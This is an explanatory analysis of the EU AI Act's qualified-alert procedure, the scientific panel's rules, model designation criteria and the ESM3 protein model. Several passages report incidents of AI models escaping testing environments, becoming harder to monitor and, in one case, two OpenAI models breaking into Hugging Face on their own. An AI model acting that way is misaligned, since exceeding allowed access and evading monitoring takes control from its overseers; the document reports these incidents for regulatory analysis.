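# Should a qualified alert from the AI Act's scientific panel force the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk?

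## What a qualified alert is and who can send one

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it regulates the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that part through its AI Office. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a particular model is dangerous, it can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

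When the scientific panel sends a qualified alert that a model is dangerous, the AI Office must currently evaluate the alert and reach a decision, but it may decide to do nothing. The Commission does not have to investigate or designate the model. Designation is a formal decision that a model poses systemic risk, and it places heavier duties on the model's provider. Whether the law should require more depends a good deal on how much the panel must know before it sends an alert and on who sits on the panel.

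### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Alerts concern general-purpose AI models only. The Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, covers a model that shows "significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. A language model that drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions meets this definition, but a chess engine does not. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider is the company or other body that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are.

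Only some of these models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as those models improve.

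A model can be classified as a systemic risk in two ways under the Act, both set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The first is through technical evaluation showing that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The second is through designation by the Commission, which can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact on its own initiative or after a qualified alert.

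The second route to systemic-risk status exists because training compute is only a proxy for capability, though a convenient one because developers can estimate it before training ends. Suppose a certain level of skill takes 2 × 10^25 operations to reach this year, and a better training method then cuts that to a quarter. The next developer can reach the same skill with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. Training compute leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions, although many current models do better on hard problems when they can use more of it. It also doesn't measure how many people use the model. A moderately capable model with a vast number of users may do more damage than a highly capable one with few, which is presumably why the number of registered users is among the criteria for designation.

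Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms allow capable models to fall below the threshold, while cheaper hardware puts more models above it, including some that are no longer near the frontier. The provider of such a model can try to persuade the Commission that it lacks high-impact capabilities, but the provider of a capable model below the threshold has little reason to come forward. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the threshold is still 10^25.

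Systemic-risk status matters because of what it adds. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and most must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on the model. For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, which the European Commission summarises in its FAQ:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
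- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Designation also removes the exemptions from ordinary paperwork for providers of free and open-source models, so it is a large change for a small developer that releases its model openly.

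These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not formally enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can now demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, have a model withdrawn from the market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand information from any provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model has systemic-risk status, so the AI Office can look into a model without designating it first. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first formal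 requests went out on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

### The two grounds for an alert

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 90* says the panel may send an alert on either of two grounds. Ground (a) is that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Ground (b) is that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk category.

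Two hypothetical cases show the difference. If security researchers found that criminals were using a model to break into hospital networks in several member states, the panel could send an alert on ground (a), whatever the model's size. If a model trained on 5 × 10^24 operations matched the world's best models on a broad set of tests, the panel could send one on ground (b), even if nobody had been harmed yet.

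Neither ground implies the other. A model well behind the frontier may pose a concrete risk if it has a dangerous flaw and thousands of products contain it. So may a model that already has systemic-risk status and therefore doesn't need designating. This matters for the proposal to make alerts binding, because designation is the natural response to a well-founded alert on ground (b) but may be irrelevant on ground (a), where an order to fix the flaw might do more good.

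Ground (b) is also oddly drafted, because one of the conditions in Article 51 is that the Commission has decided to designate the model. On a literal reading, the panel could invoke that condition only after the decision it was hoping to prompt. The sensible reading is that the panel may send an alert when it suspects that a model has the capabilities or impact that would justify designation. Article 51 supports this reading, because it lists a qualified alert among the things that can lead to the decision. The panel can also rely on the other condition, high-impact capabilities, for a model below the 10^25 threshold, because the presumption that models above the threshold have such capabilities does not imply that models below it lack them.

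For both grounds the panel needs only "reason to suspect", a low standard that anyone arguing for binding alerts has to address. Article 90 does not define the phrase, but its ordinary meaning requires only facts that point towards a conclusion, not facts that establish it. The panel does not have to prove that a model is dangerous, or even show that this is more likely than not. Ground (a) is somewhat stricter because the suspected risk has to be concrete and identifiable, so general unease about the pace of AI progress would not be enough. Ground (b) has no such qualifier, though the panel would still have to connect its suspicion to the kind of capabilities or impact that Article 51 describes.

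The required contents are modest too. An alert must give reasons, and under Article 90 it must include at least:

- a point of contact at the provider;
- a description of the relevant facts and of the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including information it has gathered on its own initiative.

The list does not include an estimate of training compute, test results, or a proposal for what the Commission should do, though a careful panel would probably supply the first two where it could. The provision on the point of contact refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", which implies that the model's status is already settled. This looks like loose drafting, because most of ground (b) would have no use if the panel could send alerts only about models already in that category.

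Only the scientific panel as a body can send a qualified alert, and a majority of its members must agree. Individual members, national governments, rival companies and engineers cannot send one. The European Commission has separately opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. These reports do not have the standing of a qualified alert, but they may well prompt the AI Office to act, since the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative.

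### The scientific panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which put Article 68 of the Act into practice, limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its impacts, and proven expertise in at least one listed field. The fields include model evaluation, cyber offence, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control and the measurement of training compute. An alert would concern much the same subjects.

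The implementing regulation also calls for one to three nationals of each EU member state, and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60. They hold 49 on the membership list that the European Commission updated on 5 November 2026. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and Liechtenstein has none. The remaining 11 members are nationals of other countries, including two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

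In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, objected to these quotas before the Commission had chosen the panel's members. Zenner wrote that member states had pressed the Commission into accepting the quotas, and doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready for the work. Zenner wanted people with direct experience of testing advanced models from outside the companies that make them. The outcome partly meets this objection, since the Commission gave 11 of the 12 unreserved seats to nationals of other countries, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But the members' names and nationalities don't show how many of the 60 could judge a frontier model for themselves. That matters because an alert needs a majority of the whole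 panel, so the few members who know a given danger best cannot send one alone.

The independence rules mainly concern ties to industry. A member may not be employed by, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the call for applications, this rule applies from the day of application until the end of the term. Each member also files a public declaration of interests, which covers close family as well as jobs, consultancies, advisory posts and research funding over the past five years. Members must declare a past job at an AI company, but it does not in itself disqualify them. This seems a reasonable compromise, since so much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies, though a provider facing an alert would surely read the declarations closely.

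The panel is much less separate from the Commission. The Commission selects the members and can dismiss those who no longer meet the conditions on independence and confidentiality or, under the call for applications, can no longer contribute effectively. It also appoints the Chair and Vice-Chair on the panel's recommendation. The members put forward Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as Chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as Vice-Chair, and both were serving in those roles by November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel's secretariat manages conflicts of interest and has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. It is provided jointly by the AI Office, which also receives the panel's alerts, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

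Under the implementing regulation, panel members may prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time, but they receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts it did not request.

The Act forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) notes. But the rules contain no test of independence from the Commission like the one for industry. In August 2026 the European Commission reported that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel's membership list that November included an Alessandro Abate.

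In its first months, the panel has worked with the AI Office more than it has issued warnings. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That report, dated 25 November, mentions no qualified alert.

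## How the panel adopts an alert and what the AI Office must do with it

A few members of the scientific panel can start an alert, because Article 7 of the European Commission's implementing regulation sets no minimum number and does not require the Chair's approval. Suppose a few members suspect that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the compute threshold, matches the world's best models at finding security flaws in software. They could begin work on an alert the same day, but they would then need evidence strong enough to persuade most of the panel, which is harder.

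### How members get evidence

The members could test the model themselves if it is on the market, and read other researchers' findings. They could also seek a hearing, where outside parties give evidence. The Chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise one if at least three members want it. The secretariat must publish the list of participants and the conclusions, so a hearing is a poor way to investigate one company's model discreetly.

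Only the provider may know some of the most useful facts, such as how much compute went into training or how the model did in the company's own tests. The panel cannot demand these facts, but it can ask the Commission to do so under Articles 15 to 17 of the regulation:

1. A rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task for the panel, writes the request.
2. At least one third of the members, or 20 out of 60, authorise the rapporteur to send it.
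3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
4. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then puts the questions to the provider.
5. The rapporteur promises to use the answers only for the stated purpose, explains how they will stay confidential, and receives access for a limited time.

The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than the task needs. In the example, a figure for training compute would be easy to justify, but a copy of all the training data would not. If the AI Office refuses the request, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, it can still withhold the provider's answers later when it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

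Members cannot appoint themselves as rapporteurs, which is a problem for those who start an alert on their own. Under Article 7, the Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the Chair, while Article 15 implies that the secretariat does. The mismatch probably matters little, since the AI Office is part of the Commission and helps run the secretariat. Either way, the members in the example need officials to appoint one of them before they can ask for the provider's information, however many colleagues support them.

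The Commission could solve this by appointing a rapporteur for an alert that members had already started. It may appoint one for any of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act, which include alerting the AI Office. Its call for applications, published three months after the regulation, expressly mentions rapporteurs for alerts.

That wording seems to come from an earlier draft of the regulation. The Commission published the draft on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. One response, the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), reproduces parts of the draft with the institute's proposed edits. There, the provision on rapporteurs covers "recommendations, opinions, or qualified alerts". In the final text, alerts appear in a separate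 sentence about members' own initiative, which doesn't mention a rapporteur. The Commission may still appoint one but doesn't have to, and an appointment would not get the members paid for an alert that the AI Office had not requested.

Even if a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors, the members who assist with the task, may see what the provider sends. Article 7 provides for two contributors, so three members would read the evidence and the other 57 would have to rely on their account of it. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but it makes the panel's vote a weaker check on the evidence than one would expect from 60 experts.

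### The vote

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 votes when the panel has all 60, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If 45 members voted, 30 in favour and 15 against, the alert would fail even though two-thirds of them supported it.

The panel's rules of procedure could make it easier to adopt an alert. The regulation requires these rules to cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel used this method for an alert, members too busy to reply would help it pass instead of blocking it. A provider might then dispute whether silence amounts to the majority decision that Article 18 requires.

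The secretariat must publish the panel's rules of procedure on a Commission website. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, has the members' biographies and declarations of interests but no mention of any rules. The panel may have adopted rules that are not mentioned there. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes companies and civil society groups, adopted its own rules on 16 November.

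The Commission originally proposed a higher bar. Judging by the Future of Life Institute's edits, the draft required a "qualified" majority, which the institute wanted to replace with a simple one. Its response does not give the exact share, but a two-thirds rule, for example, would have meant 40 votes. The institute called the higher bar unnecessary because an alert does not automatically lead to designation. The Commission did lower the bar, but anyone who now wants alerts to be binding has to address the institute's argument, because it would no longer apply if alerts automatically led to designation.

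The Commission also relaxed the rules on who may vote. The draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). The final text expressly rules out only employment and contracts. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal news summary, describes the change as a narrowing from a blanket prohibition on potential interests. A member who owns shares in an AI company, for example, must declare them, but the regulation does not expressly disqualify shareholders.

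### What the AI Office must do within two weeks

The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure online interface, which must also allow the panel to correct, modify or withdraw an alert. The regulation does not specify who may withdraw an alert or whether withdrawal requires another vote. This could matter if a provider persuaded some members that they had made a mistake.

Under Article 19, the AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to launch any measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. Those articles cover demands for information, evaluations of the model and orders to the provider. If the Office launches no measure, it must close the alert. Before launching one, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

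A demand for information counts as a measure, so the AI Office can comply with Article 19 just by sending the provider questions. The regulation sets no deadline for anything after that. The secretariat must then appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. They need not be the members who prepared the alert.

Designation is not on the list of measures. In the example, the panel's evidence might be complete enough for the Commission to be ready to designate the model at once. On a literal reading of Article 19, the AI Office would still have to close the alert, because it had launched none of the listed measures. The Commission could designate the model anyway, and the AI Office could avoid having to close the alert by sending the provider a question first. But the Commission seems to have written Article 19 with investigations in mind,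 and making alerts lead directly to designation would require amending it.

The AI Office can also postpone the two-week deadline, which runs from the day it receives the "complete" alert. At any time before deciding, it may ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives.

Suppose the panel sends its alert on 1 March, making the deadline 15 March. On 12 March the AI Office asks for an estimate of the model's training compute, which the panel supplies on 9 April. The alert is complete only on that day, so the two weeks start again and the deadline moves to 23 April.

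Article 19 does not limit how often the AI Office may do this or restrict the questions to matters the panel can look into by itself. If only the provider knows the answer, the members need a rapporteur and the support of 20 colleagues, and the AI Office then has another two weeks to consider their request before the provider receives any question.

An AI Office that took the alert seriously would have little reason to send the panel through this process, because it could ask the provider directly. But the deadline would do little to hurry an AI Office that preferred to wait, and the regulation attaches no consequence to missing it. The wording is also careless, because it refers to information from "the requesting member" to support "the request", although an alert comes from the whole panel. Almost the same sentence appears in the article on requests for provider information, where it makes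 sense, so the Commission may have copied it from there.

Even with its loophole, the two-week deadline is better for the panel than no deadline, and the draft appears to have had none. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained that the draft set no deadline for "requests from the Panel". The complaint directly follows a sentence about both alerts and information requests, so it probably covers both, although the council's proposed amendment dealt only with information requests.

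### Closing an alert without giving reasons

The AI Office has to tell the panel why it refuses to ask a provider for information, but not why it closes an alert. This is hard to justify, since an alert is the more serious step and needs the support of more members.

| | Request for provider information | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed on a panel of 60 | 20 members | 31 members |
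| Who can submit it | A rapporteur | The panel as a body |
| Time for the AI Office to decide | Two weeks from the complete request | Two weeks from the complete alert |
| Reasons if the AI Office declines | Required | Not required |
| What the AI Board hears | Regular reports on all requests and decisions | Notice before the AI Office launches a measure |

The last row means the member states might not learn of an alert that the AI Office has closed. The AI Office could choose to tell them, but Article 19 requires notice only before the Office launches a measure.

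The public might not learn of it either. Article 12 lists what the secretariat must publish about the panel's work, including its "opinions or recommendations" but not its alerts. A lawyer could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, since Article 12 covers opinions given in the course of the panel's tasks, and alerting is one of them. But the Commission's call for applications lists alerts separately from opinions and recommendations, as the draft did, which suggests that the Commission regards them as different documents. In the call, the Commission also promises transparency in general terms, with exceptions only to protect certain public or private interests. This supports publication, but the call does not have the force of a regulation.

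The Future of Life Institute proposed publishing alerts, without the names of models and providers, and a summary of what the AI Office decided. The final text includes neither proposal.

Publishing an alert could reveal a weakness that criminals could use before the provider fixes it, or harm a company's reputation over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. These risks justify delaying publication or removing details, but they don't explain why the AI Office may keep its reasons from the panel, whose members already have a duty of confidentiality.

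The duty of confidentiality also limits what members can do if they disagree with the AI Office's decision to close an alert. The Commission can dismiss a member who discloses confidential information, so taking a provider's data to the press would be risky. Members could instead ask the panel to adopt a new alert, since the regulation does not forbid a second one about the same model. But without knowing why the AI Office closed the first, they would have to guess what was missing.

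### The panel's work in October and November 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, took part in the panel's special meeting on 9 October about the loss-of-control incidents. According to the European Commission's page on the panel, the meeting also covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and how well people can monitor what models are doing. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen called the EU's existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents on the same day.

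Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The same doubt applies to alerts, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A provider could therefore object that an alert about an unreleased model fell outside Article 90. The panel would have a stronger case if a model already on the market had the same weakness.

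The AI Office, with the panel's help, sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's account of the panel's November meeting. The Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. According to press coverage that Uuk summarises, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

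Contributing questions in this way looks easier than using the formal procedure, because the Commission's account does not mention a rapporteur or the support of one third of the members. But this approach depends on the AI Office wanting to ask the questions. Helping to write a question also does not give members a clear right to see the answer, because the regulation ties access to a formal request from the panel.

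An alert would probably have added little here, because its main effect is to make the AI Office decide whether to use its powers, and the AI Office was already using them. Designation probably didn't matter either, since both companies' leading models are almost certainly above the compute threshold. A better test of the procedure would be a case that worried the panel but not the AI Office.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the priorities for which it needs scientific advice, and invited members to suggest topics for future work. Members then discussed the scope of the panel's initial work on model evaluations, loss of control, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

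The panel does not appear to have sent an alert by early December 2026. It may have sent one that the AI Office closed without outsiders hearing of it, because the regulation does not clearly require anyone to publish alerts. But the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects in late November, so it probably has not sent one yet.

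## How a model below the compute threshold can be designated

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the compute threshold, with or without an alert. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually become public. Until then, the Act's wording is the best guide to how designation would work, though it has some odd gaps.

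### What the Commission must find

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission may decide that a model has either capabilities or an impact equivalent to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 52(4) says only that the Commission "may" designate such a model, so it is not required to, however strong the evidence.

The Commission must base its decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

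- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens, the small units into which developers divide it;
- the training compute, or an estimate based on the cost, time or energy that training took;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind;
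- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not set how much each criterion counts or what result is enough for designation. In the earlier example, a model at half the compute threshold matches the world's best at finding software security flaws. Its test results would support designation even if only 200 European firms used it. The provider could reply that one outstanding skill does not make a model equivalent to the most advanced ones, which are good at many things. The Commission would have to answer that argument, because below the threshold it cannot rely on the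 presumption and has to make the case itself.

### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

A provider could admit that its model has high-impact capabilities and still argue that the Commission must separately show a systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports this argument, since it also requires a significant impact on the Union market and harm that can spread at scale. So does Article 52, which lets a provider above the threshold avoid systemic-risk status by showing that its model, "due to its specific characteristics", presents no systemic risk. Given that option, it would be strange if the Commission could designate a model below the threshold on test results alone.

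But the test under Article 51 is a model's capabilities or impact, and Annex XIII does not require a finding that harm is likely. The Commission would still be wise to explain how a model's capabilities could lead to large-scale harm, in case a court asks. This would be easy enough for the model that finds security flaws, since criminals could use it against hospitals and banks in many countries.

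Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, make a broader criticism of the link between capability and systemic risk. They point out that research on systemic risk in finance focuses more on how failures spread between institutions than on the properties of any single one. They warn that a compute threshold may cover a model that was expensive to train but has little role in society, and miss a smaller one built into critical infrastructure. They don't think Annex XIII solves the problem, because its criteria remain tied to the "most advanced" models.

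The word "impact" in Article 51 and the criteria on users seem to allow the Commission to designate a mediocre model that millions of people use. But the provider would argue that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which its model lacks. Designating a model for its reach alone would therefore be riskier in court than designating one for its capabilities.

### Article 52 cites the wrong kind of alert

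Article 52(4) refers only to alerts under Article 90(1)(a), which covers concrete risks at Union level. Omitting point (b) seems backwards, because that point concerns classification.

The mistake, if it is one, makes little difference at present. Article 51(1)(b) mentions qualified alerts without limiting them to one ground, and the Commission can always use the evidence from an alert on ground (b) to designate the model on its own initiative. The panel could also invoke both grounds where the facts allow. But changing "may" to "shall" in Article 52(4) to make alerts binding would leave out alerts on ground (b), which matter most. It would also require amending Article 19 of the implementing regulation on alerts, which does not list designation among its measures.

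The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, did not correct the citation. Its text on EUR-Lex shows no change to Articles 51, 52 and 90 to 94 or Annex XIII. It restates the Commission's power to update Annex XIII by a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. The Commission could use that power to add a criterion, but not to rewrite the reference to alerts in Article 52.

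The omnibus gave some national authorities a stronger procedure. If one of them asks the AI Office to investigate an AI system that the Office supervises, the Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it must either say that it intends to act or explain why it will not. The legislators did not give the scientific panel a similar right to an explanation.

### What the AI Office can do before designation

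The AI Office can start with Article 91, which lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. This power matters more for a model without systemic-risk status, because its provider has no duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents. The EU can be slow to learn of incidents even at the largest companies. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

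Under Article 92, the AI Office can itself evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. For the second purpose, Article 92(1)(b) refers to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Read literally, this means the AI Office cannot use the power to find out whether a model should be given that status.

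There are several ways around this. Anyone can test a model that is already on the market, though only with the access that ordinary customers have. The AI Office could also argue that an evaluation was a compliance check, since it could show whether the provider should have notified the Commission. Article 52 requires providers to do so within two weeks of a model reaching high-impact capabilities, even if the model is below the threshold.

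A qualified alert might give the Commission another way to evaluate a model that nobody has yet classified. After an alert on either ground, Article 90 allows the Commission to use the powers in that section of the Act "for the purpose of assessing the matter". The Commission could argue that this includes such an evaluation. The provider would argue that Article 92's own conditions still apply after an alert. If the Commission won, an alert would have a legal effect that the AI Office could not produce by itself, which would make alerts more useful even without a duty to designate.

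The gap also affects what the Commission can order under Article 93. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it cannot use this power if the AI Office cannot evaluate the model. The separate power to restrict or withdraw a model does not expressly depend on an evaluation, although withdrawing a model without one would be hard to defend as proportionate.

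### The 2026 rules on evaluations and proceedings

The Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They also cover proceedings that may lead to a fine, but they contain no procedure for designating a model and cannot widen the Commission's power under Article 92.

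Where the AI Office can evaluate a model, the Commission may ask for the source code, the model's weights (its learned parameters) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can demand all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. It may also make the provider switch off logging of the tests where this is necessary to keep them confidential, because a company that could watch the tests might learn what the evaluators were looking for.

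The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel to carry out an evaluation without a separate selection process. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected in its response to the draft rules, partly because the panel also sends alerts. The concern is reasonable, since a member who voted for an alert might later help decide whether it was right. The final rules let providers raise concerns about an expert's independence, but they do not bar members who supported the alert from the evaluation.

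In urgent cases, the rules also allow the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. CCIA Europe argued that this power goes beyond the AI Act and that providers should have a right to be heard first. The Commission kept the power and did not add that right to the provision. But it can use the power only if there is an apparent infringement of the Act. The provider of a model without systemic-risk status has no duty under Article 55 to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a dangerous model may involve no infringement. Designation would impose those duties, and an apparent breach of them could then justify interim measures.

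### What the provider can do

A provider could insist on a hearing before designation, although Article 52(4) does not describe one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees people a hearing before an authority takes an individual decision that would adversely affect them. Article 94 of the Act also gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's market surveillance rules, which normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts.

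The 2026 rules give a provider more detailed rights when it faces a fine, but they do not apply to designation. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted file, but the provider has no right to the scientific panel's internal documents. To see the evidence behind an alert before designation, a provider would have to rely on the Charter's more general right of access to its file.

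The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model once six months have passed since designation. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The provider might show, for example, that newer models had advanced so far that its own no longer had high-impact capabilities. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

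The provider can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the designation, normally within two months of receiving the decision. The provider's extra duties continue in the meantime unless the court suspends them. EU judges generally leave complex technical assessments to the Commission and look for clear errors, inadequate reasons or an unfair procedure. Under the current law, a provider probably could not challenge the alert itself, because an alert does not change the provider's legal duties.

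### ESM3, a protein model

The hardest part of designating a specialised model may be showing that it is general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that biologists use to design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and ESM3 predicts the missing parts. The model comes in sizes of 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, but the larger two are available only through the developer's interface, which filters requests for safety.

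Qureshi and colleagues want the duties of systemic-risk status to apply to ESM3 because it might help someone develop a biological weapon. They judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. As they acknowledge, these judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than on experiments. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

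Their figure for training compute needs correcting. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

For the 98-billion-parameter version, the same calculation gives about 4.5 × 10^23, and repeated training on some of the data could account for the rest of the published figure. That figure is therefore almost certainly for the largest version, which would be at about a tenth of the 10^25 threshold. The smallest version would be at less than a thousandth of the threshold.

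| Annex XIII criterion | ESM3 | Does it support designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 to 98 billion | Little by itself |
| Training data | 771 billion tokens | Little by itself |
| Training compute | About 10^24 operations for the largest version | No |
| Inputs and outputs | Protein sequences, structures and functions | Yes, the annex names biological sequences |
| Capabilities | At the frontier of protein design in 2024, but with little autonomy | Partly |
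| Business users | Unknown | Unclear |
| End-users | Unknown, and free downloads are hard to count | Unclear |

The best argument for designating ESM3 is that the annex mentions biological sequences and refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output. This suggests that the Commission could compare ESM3 with other biological models instead of chatbots. But the Commission would need current test results, because a model that led its field in 2024 may no longer do so.

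The Commission can designate ESM3 only if it is a general-purpose model, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that it is not. Under their rough test, a general-purpose model generates language, images or video and is trained with more than 10^23 operations. ESM3 generates proteins, and its smallest version probably fails the compute criterion too, although Qureshi and colleagues think it passes that criterion easily. The guidelines emphasize language because it is useful for communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning, and they give models of weather and physical systems as examples that fall outside the definition.

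The Act itself makes it easier than the guidelines do to count ESM3 as a general-purpose model. It doesn't specify whether a "wide range of distinct tasks" can all belong to one field, and ESM3 can predict structures, identify functions and design new proteins. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, also says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 has that many parameters. The guidelines are also not binding, and they call for a case-by-case assessment.

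A test of broad mental abilities might not help ESM3 qualify, because a protein model would probably do badly on much of it. Burden and colleagues proposed such a test in 2025, covering comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning, among other things (Sun, Parker and colleagues, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026).

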